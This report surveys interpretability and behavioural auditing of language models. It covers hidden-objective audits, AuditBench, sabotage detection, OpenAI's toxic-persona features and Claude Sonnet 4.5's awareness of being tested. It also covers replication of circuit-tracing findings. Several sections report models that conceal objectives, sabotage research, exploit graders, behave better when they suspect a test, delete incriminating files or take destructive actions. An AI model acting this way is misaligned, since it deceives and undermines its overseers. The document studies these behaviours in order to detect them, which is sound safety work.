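### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams that did not know the objective look for it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

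The result shows that people can find a goal that a model has learned to conceal. It provides much less evidence about sparse autoencoders, since searching the training data was a good alternative, as Marks, the study's first author, has noted. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of one tool from the teams' skill and luck. For example, if only one team lacked a tool and only one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that they were the same team even if the tool made no difference.

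People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use language models as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel with models given planted behaviours, and uncovered seven of the ten behaviours. Anthropic developed that agent for its assessment of Claude 4.

### What each tool adds to an audit

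For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them Anthropic fellows or staff, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways.

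Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a second language model checked whether any was right. The team ran this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
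| Writing the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's activations. In each, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the investigator. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

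The autoencoder tool used Goodfire's dictionary for the same model. It ran 50 general prompts, listed the most active features at each token, and filtered out places where the features had no common theme. The tool provided little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, did better and beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

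The tools' effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. A company that tested its tools only on the easier models would overestimate how well the tools work.

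The autoencoder's best case involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. People hope features will work this way in audits. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case to show a tool making a difference. The investigator also succeeded more often with other tools, in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two text-based tools.

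In another case, the investigator failed even though the features were informative. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the tests. The dictionary showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating. Casper argued in 2023 that coming up with a hypothesis is the hard part of interpretability, and here it was still hard with a list of relevant features.

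A better investigator than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even in 2025, might get more from the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of the tools' output as they improve. The planted behaviours also came from brief, narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. That should have helped the tools that read activations, so their poor results are stronger evidence against them.

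*How to train your model organism* (2026), a later study, suggests that the choice of test model can decide the outcome of an audit. The study planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and had an agent look for them. The agent's success with ordinary prompting correlated at 0.79 with how readily each model stated its bias. An auditor who does well on models that readily state their biases may therefore do badly on one that does not.

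### Catching saboteurs from their behaviour

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the procedure that Anthropic uses on its own models before release. They gave five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 knowledge of the company's internal work and trained three of them to sabotage that work. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in real assessments, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

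Bowman classified all five models correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97 percent to each saboteur and below 50 percent to each harmless model. Coin flips would get all five right about 3 percent of the time. The audit relied on what the models did and wrote, and used no dictionary or probe.

The automated auditor's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor's summaries of single transcripts usually flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged over thousands of transcripts, because even the harmless models misbehaved erratically. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An audit that reads activations could lose evidence in the same way if it reports only averages.

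The saboteur models were easy to detect because nobody had trained them to hide, and some models' aims were explicit in their written reasoning. Interpretability would be more valuable against a model that conceals its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform. Still, Treutlein and colleagues gave Anthropic's behavioural audit a test with known answers and harmless models for comparison, which most uses of interpretability before release lack.

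### OpenAI's persona features

Other researchers had already found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a behaviour called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect. For each subject, the team wrote 6,000 questions and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

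To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model before and after the bad training on 44 test prompts and calculated each feature's change in average strength:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f_i^{\,\mathrm{after}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f_i^{\,\mathrm{before}}\right]$$

The researchers kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original model with each one. For the most promising features, they raised the steering strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less. This left ten features that made GPT-4o misbehave when amplified and reduced misbehaviour in the badly trained copies when suppressed.

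The strongest feature was one for a "toxic persona". In ordinary text it activates on speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on role-play requests meant to get around safeguards. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. These characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the character and all its other habits.

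*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* supports this account in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models to nearly their original rate of such answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

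### Whether the features gave a warning

OpenAI found evidence for an early warning in an experiment that varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Misaligned answers appeared at 75 percent bad examples when these were insecure code, and at 25 percent when they were subtly wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active at 5 percent, when the misalignment score was still zero.

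The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed more deception and more attempts to undermine oversight. The feature's increased activity therefore indicated a problem that the main test missed.

A useful alarm must also not go off after harmless training. The change in this feature perfectly separated OpenAI's misaligned models from the rest, but the team had ranked its features using nine of those misaligned models, which makes the result weaker evidence. The copies trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test because they played no part in the ranking. The Anthropic fellows' features in Llama and Qwen also rose after training on good medical advice, so a developer would need to know how large a rise is normal before treating one as a warning.

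An audit would also have to find the right feature without already knowing about the problem. OpenAI tried this by ranking features on the training data alone, ignoring the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person reading 100 descriptions might well have noticed them, but the team did not test this. The team also still relied on the known bad behaviour to identify which features mattered.

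OpenAI acknowledged that its case was easy. The team already knew of the misbehaviour and could reproduce it at will, and the extra training was short and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to stand out. Reading the models' output also helped. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, the model sometimes named a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

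The remedy did not depend on features either. Thirty-five steps of further training on secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1 percent, and the same amount of training on good health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. The autoencoder provided an explanation, which the team thought it had reached faster than it would have with simpler methods.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the awareness of being tested

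The assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied these tools to a production model before release. The model behaved very well in tests but often wrote that it was being tested, so the release decision depended partly on whether it would behave worse when it believed nobody was checking.

Anthropic first compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one, much as OpenAI had compared GPT-4o before and after training. The comparison used honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. Several of the features that had grown most on these scenarios concerned fake or fictional content. These features had hardly changed on ordinary documents. This was a discovery in the sense that the method ranked the features without anyone having to name "fake or suspicious content" in advance.

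A simpler technique pointed the same way without using any features. The researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier model by adjusting the scores that each gives to possible next tokens:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{amplified}} = \ell_{\mathrm{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{new}} - \ell_{\mathrm{old}})$$

Suppose the old model scores "test" one point below the only alternative, and the new model scores them equally. The probability of "test" is 27 percent in the old model and 50 percent in the new one. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raises it to 73 percent. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 identified the honeypots as tests more often, and earlier in its answers.

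The researchers then suppressed the model's sense of being tested. They used ten autoencoder features and four directions built by subtracting the activations on one sentence from those on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". For a feature with direction $v$, the intervention was

$$x' = x - c\,\bar{r}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer and $c$ sets the strength.

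| Test | Unsteered: remarks on being tested | Unsteered: misaligned actions | Highest rate of misaligned actions after suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

As a control, the researchers pushed the model along ten random features with the same strength as the chosen ones. This produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If every push of that size caused misconduct on 1 percent of prompts, the probability that at least one of the 14 directions would reach 8 percent would be less than one in 5,000. The control is less exact for the four sentence-based directions, because the researchers did not scale them to the same length.

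Anthropic could not rule out other explanations. Its directions may have mixed the idea of a test with ideas about right and wrong, or steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing it at all, which is unusual even when a model misbehaves.

The team also checked whether feature activity predicted which of 1,000 answers, given by the early version without steering, were misaligned. Among answers that did not mention a test, it did so slightly better than chance, so the features account for only a small part of the ordinary variation in behaviour.

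Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in other ways, since its highest rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots under steering was still below Sonnet 4's rate without steering. This is the most convincing use of interpretability in a published assessment, because it measured a suspected effect in a real model and included a control. The dictionary was most useful for showing what had changed during training. Directions built from a pair of sentences also worked for steering, and they were very easy to make.

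### The 2026 assessments

In April 2026, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the researchers used gradients, as in the attribution method from the Sonnet work, to find the features that most affected the model's actions. Anthropic made this kind of analysis a routine part of its assessments, starting with Claude Opus 4.7.

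The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of its activations indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This affects the choice of remedy, because a model that already recognises a rule doesn't need it explained.

The same card measured how often the model privately took account of being graded. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), this happened in about 24 percent of training episodes in programming tasks with a high risk of cheating the grader, and about 6 percent involved an attempt to exploit the grader. The model almost never mentioned this in its text. This affected how it presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but not the code.

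This finding shows what reading a model's text can miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about its grading in its written chain of thought. That measure excludes anything the model does not write down, so it can't establish whether OpenAI's models are more forthcoming than Anthropic's. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable.

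For its newest model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave an investigator interpretability tools and had it review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

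These percentages are hard to take at face value without knowing how often the judge is wrong. If a share $p$ of transcripts truly involves such awareness, and the judge detects it with probability $s$ and raises a false alarm with probability $f$, then the reported share is

$$R = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If $s$ is 80 percent and $f$ is 10 percent, a reported 43 percent means a true share of about 47 percent. If $f$ is 30 percent instead, the true share is 26 percent. The rise from earlier models is more reliable than the 43 percent figure itself, provided that the judge's errors stayed about the same.

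A language model acting as judge might also favour text from related models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test in which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 rated transcripts less than 0.2 points higher, out of 10, when told that Claude had written them. This suggests little favouritism, but it doesn't show that a judge interprets features correctly.

cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of testing changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. The Sonnet 4.5 assessment had tried to measure exactly that. A partial answer came from outside the company within days of the release, using no interpretability at all. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt of one honeypot stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour.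 Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, took the forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57 and 53 percent.

peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers a single scenario. But it measures a change in conduct, which the 43 percent figure does not. The two methods complement each other, since the added line shows what happens when a model is told about a test, and only the activations can show whether it suspects one on its own.

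Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as simple, structured overviews of how the company designed and evaluated each model. The company last updated the card for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the company's turn to pragmatic interpretability, cites the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment in support of that change. It also raises the question of how researchers would notice if a practice task had stopped resembling the real problem, which applies to every audit of a planted behaviour as well.

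### Effects on release decisions

Interpretability has had a clearer effect on what companies report about their models than on what they release. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 after finding that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It concluded that evaluations needed to become more realistic, and recommended that interpretability analyses of this kind become a standard part of assessments before release.

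Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable model to date and decided against a general release, which is the most prominent decision to hold a model back. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) attributes that decision to the model's abilities in cybersecurity. The features for concealment and manipulation added to the evidence about the model's risks, but nothing in this account suggests that they determined the decision.

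With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company changed its judgement because of things models had done, whereas several rounds of findings about internal awareness had not visibly changed it. In November, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), with the highest score for awareness of testing among the four models in cheema's comparison.

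A finding may still influence a decision without determining it. Someone who learns that a model's activations contain no sign of a feared motive may approve a release with more confidence, and there would be little public evidence of that effect. The effect would also be hard to evaluate, because the same company runs the assessment, interprets it, and has a commercial interest in the result.

OpenAI has a more routine use for probes in measuring dangerous abilities. A model that refuses to answer questions about biology can look less capable than it is. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a review of the Astra card, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it uses probes to identify refusals and counts those refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper bound on the model's ability. The reviewer suspected that the few large jumps in Astra's scores came from this adjustment.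 If so, the adjustment made the model look more dangerous than the raw scores did, which is the safer error when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

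## What outsiders could check

Anthropic measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it no longer suspects it is being tested. Outsiders can't repeat this measurement because it requires access to the model's activations. Most results on production models have the same limitation, so outsiders can check them only as far as the company's published material allows.

At a minimum, outsiders can read the examples that the researchers chose. With a feature browser, they can also draw features at random and see whether they make sense. If the company has described its method well enough, another team can try it on a different model. A different result may mean that the first one was wrong, or simply that the two models differ. Rerunning the reported experiment is the only one of these checks that can catch a mistake in the original measurements, and it requires the original model and dictionary.

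### What each lab released

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Secret | Secret | Secret | Public |
| Model size | Secret | Secret | Secret | 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Dictionary weights | Secret | Secret for GPT-4, public for GPT-2 small | Secret | Public |
| Training code | Equations and a written recipe | Public | Equations, plus code for the graph viewer | Not on the release list |
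| Training data | Secret | Not on the release list | Secret, but the printed examples come from open datasets | Not on the release list |
| Feature browser | Pages for individual features | Viewer for GPT-4 and GPT-2 small | Interactive graphs for the case studies | Neuronpedia |
| Publication | Anthropic's site (2024), arXiv (2026) | ICLR 2025, a peer-reviewed conference | Anthropic's site (2025) | Technical report |
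| Fullest check open to outsiders | Trying the method on another model | The same, plus rerunning the GPT-2 small tests | Trying the method on another model | Rerunning the reported tests |

On the Sonnet pages, a reader who clicks on a feature that Templeton and colleagues discuss sees a random sample of the texts that activate it. Random sampling guards against texts picked to make the feature look good, but Anthropic still chose the feature. OpenAI's viewer covers all 16 million latents in its GPT-4 dictionary, so a reader can pick latents that nobody at OpenAI singled out.

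Neither browser lets a reader test a feature on new text, because that requires running the model. Readers therefore can't use them to run the sensitivity test that Tian and colleagues applied to Gemma Scope. That test was possible because Google DeepMind had published the dictionaries for a model that anyone can use. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also offers a notebook tutorial for the second suite and recommends which dictionaries to use for steering and for tracing circuits.

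Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's results. Gao and colleagues used only GPT-2 small to test how well simple text patterns explained latents and how focused the latents' effects were. Outsiders have that model and its autoencoders, so they can repeat both tests. But they can't check the finding that GPT-4, with its activations rebuilt by an autoencoder, performs like a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

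The Haiku graphs show readers the detail behind the paper's simplified diagrams, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as "highly distilled and subjectively determined". Readers can open the full graph for the rhyme about the rabbit and consider whether the features in a group belong together, but they can't test this by intervening on Haiku.

### Two retired models

Until recently, outsiders could at least check how the models behaved. For example, they could test whether the steps Haiku wrote out for a calculation changed depending on the hint it was given.

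Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on July 21, 2025, according to the AI Tools History Archive's *Anthropic Claude 2 and Sonnet 3 models*, and Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Requests to a retired model fail, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks such dates. Its list covers only Anthropic's own developer service, so Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms may have retired the models on different dates. Even there, customers would receive only text, not activations. In practice, only Anthropic can rerun the Sonnet and Haiku experiments, and only if it has kept the models and dictionaries.

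### Reasons for secrecy

Templeton and colleagues wrote that Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They said this was why they withheld its size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer.

Leaving off units may look like excessive caution, but the numbers would have revealed part of Sonnet's design. Training a dictionary of $F$ features on $T$ tokens takes about

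$$C \approx 12\, D\, F\, T$$

arithmetic operations, where $D$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Anyone who knows the other three quantities can solve for $D$. If a run with a million features and 10 billion tokens took $10^{21}$ operations, for example, the stream would have about 8,300 dimensions. Publishing the dictionary would give the number away directly, since each feature's direction is a list of $D$ numbers.

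The competitive reason is therefore easy to understand. The safety reason is harder to assess, because a dictionary is of little use for steering a model whose weights are secret. Both reasons presumably weaken with time, although a retired model may share parts of its design with its successors. The version of the Sonnet paper that Anthropic posted to arXiv in May 2026, ten months after retiring the model, still did not give the model's size.

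Éric Jacopin, who tried to repeat the rhyming experiment, made the most direct case against secrecy. He argues in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) that because Anthropic used a proprietary model and tools, the finding remains "a single-lab observation" until others reproduce it on models they trained independently. The finding may still be right, but outsiders have to trust the people who reported it, which is an awkward basis for using interpretability to judge whether the same company's models are safe.

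### Publication and review

OpenAI's paper went through the most formal review. Gao and colleagues presented it as a poster and a talk at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in April 2025. The referees could examine the reasoning and the code, but they had no more access to GPT-4 than other outsiders.

The Sonnet paper was on Anthropic's own site for two years before it appeared on arXiv, which screens papers but does not referee them. In the arXiv abstract, the team acknowledges that it lacks rigorous ways to evaluate whether features faithfully capture the model's computations. The arXiv version also keeps the broad statement about interpretable features that Casper objected to in 2024. The paper refers readers to Anthropic's April 2024 notes for details of the training recipe. Anthropic asks readers to treat those notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature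 paper.

Both Haiku papers appeared on the same site in March 2025. A year later, a paper that Ameisen co-wrote still cited the site's version of *Circuit Tracing*, which suggests that no journal or conference version existed by then. Most published outside scrutiny of the Haiku work consists of attempts to repeat it.

### Open tools for circuit tracing

Those attempts became much easier when Anthropic's fellowship programme produced an open version of the method. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that builds an attribution graph from a single prompt, displays it, and lets the user change features and see how the output changes. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters on one GPU, whereas earlier open software was limited to 2 billion. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps most of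 their weights on disk and loads them as needed.

People without suitable hardware can build graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025, when the site added steering and support for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention, and listed a volunteer's software for replicating interpretability papers.

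The library isn't fully independent of the original work, since Lindsey and Ameisen are among its four authors. But EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote their own versions, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. A mistake in Anthropic's software would be unlikely to recur in all of them.

Fewer transcoders than software tools are publicly available. When Jacopin ran the rhyming experiments, a single contributor had released the only public cross-layer transcoders, three sets for two small models. Others have appeared since, but training them is demanding. Storing the activations from a billion tokens across all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes over 130 terabytes.

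### The capitals circuit

Haiku's two-step route from Dallas to Austin has held up best. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published an account of replications, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. On a similar prompt, Gemma 2 2B first activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". Its graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin, as Haiku's had.

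Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested how regularly this happens. They had a language model group a graph's features by their descriptions, which researchers had done slowly by hand. The automatic grouping found the intermediate step for 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. These results support a general claim far better than one prompt about Dallas does, but an intervention is still needed to show that the model uses a labelled group.

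They also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had another language model pick out the ones worth a person's attention. They were looking for interesting graphs and did not measure how many of the 1,000 were correct, but the same software could help measure that.

### The rhyming experiment

Anthropic's researchers were most surprised that Haiku chose "rabbit" at the line break and then wrote a line leading up to it. That result has been much harder to reproduce. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) separate these two abilities. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word, and plans backward if the representation also causes it to write a lead-in that suits the word.

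They looked for both in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with a very short plan. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is about to write "accountant". The 14B model got "an" right more than 80 percent of the time, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed. So the larger Qwen models plan backward, at least by one word.

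For couplets, the researchers steered the model by weakening the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The 14B model showed forward planning by producing the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a 60 percent success rate for ordinary rhymes. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from a line the model had written under steering and from one it had written normally, then had the steered model finish both. It was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the steered line than from the normal line, so steering had not produced a better lead-in.

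The graphs suggest that, near the end of the second line, Qwen instead retrieves the rhyme from the first line and selects a word that fits. Lindsey and colleagues had originally expected Haiku to improvise like this. Hanna and Ameisen did find a minority of couplets in which features for a specific word were active slightly early, for instance before the phrase "in the night". Ameisen helped write the Haiku papers, so hostility towards them can't explain the mostly negative result.

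Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested larger models from three families with methods that take less compute and need no transcoder. First they trained linear probes to predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. In all three families, the probes worked better on larger models. Then they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time in Gemma 3 27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

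Only Gemma 3 27B used the information stored at the line break, although the probes alone would have suggested that all the large models plan there. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Ordinary attribution graphs leave out this kind of step. The 63 percent estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The experiment also moved a rhyming sound rather than a chosen word, so it confirms the location of Haiku's plan more than its content.

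*What's the plan?* (2026) is a steering study of models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It used 20 pairs of rhyming sounds, with 105 first lines for each sound. According to Ma and Rui's summary, most of these models also kept the rhyme at the last word.

Jacopin's experiment shows how a replication can seem to succeed when it has not. It ran two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, on a single consumer graphics card. Injecting a feature for "around" into Gemma raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46 percent, but only at one position in the prompt. Haiku had shown the same kind of spike, and the first version of the paper, in April 2026, presented the result as a replication.

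However, Haiku's spike was at the line break, while Gemma's was at the last token before the rhyming word. Intervening at that last token changes what the model is about to write, which is weak evidence that it had planned anything. After conference reviews and more experiments, Jacopin published a correction in July stating that the line break is "causally inert" in both models. Outside review and access to open models exposed the error within three months.

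It is unclear whether Haiku plans because it is larger. Planning becomes more common with size within the Qwen family, but Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B does. Outsiders can't place Haiku on this scale because Anthropic has not disclosed its size.

### Numbers and lengths

Goodfire tried circuit tracing on a mechanism that was already known. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder, with about 590,000 features, to see whether circuit tracing would find the same mechanism.

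The simple rule emerged only in part from the features. Many influential features responded to larger numbers. But one promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The company had selected features using the single prompt about 1711, which favours features specific to numbers near 11, and it chose the published examples by hand. The neurons and the features may be two descriptions of one computation, but someone who saw only the features would probably not have guessed the simple rule.

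The joint account gives a more general reason for this, which is that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate pieces. This also affects Anthropic's explanation of how Haiku adds. Other researchers have evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, yet attribution graphs of addition show a collection of look-up features, such as Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9. Interventions on Haiku show that these features affect the answer, but not whether they are the mechanism or fragments of a simpler one.

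Anthropic's finding that Haiku tracks the length of a line along a curve has held up better. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) first studied a model writing sentences of a requested length and found a circuit that counts down to the end. The model used the same circuit for many other tasks, and the circuit represented length and position with the same geometry found in Haiku.

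### Findings that small models cannot test

The open models that outsiders can trace are too weak to really replicate some of the Haiku results, so the findings with the most bearing on safety are among the least checked. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to study written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer, but Qwen3 14B and smaller models struggle with such tasks. The joint account describes the small models' behaviour as often less "exciting" than Haiku's and reports that error terms frequently block the important part of a graph.

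Outsiders have made some progress on questions of their own. *ADAG* found groups of components responsible for a jailbreak that gets harmful advice out of Llama 3.1 8B, and could steer the model with them. Gemma Scope 2 provides transcoders for a 27B model, which should allow harder tests than the early replications. However, Google DeepMind warns that tracing circuits in the bigger models can take a lot of computation.

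Shared computing can help with that cost. Hanna and colleagues planned to connect their library to NDIF, a remote cluster where researchers run experiments on the internals of open models without owning the hardware. A company could offer something similar for a closed model by running an outsider's intervention and returning only the model's answers and the strengths of selected features. The company would have to limit requests, since enough of them could reveal details it wants to protect.

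Outsiders have so far had looser arrangements, such as Dehaene and Naccache's correspondence with Anthropic about its workspace paper. Such an exchange can improve a paper, but the company still decides which experiments to run and which results to share.
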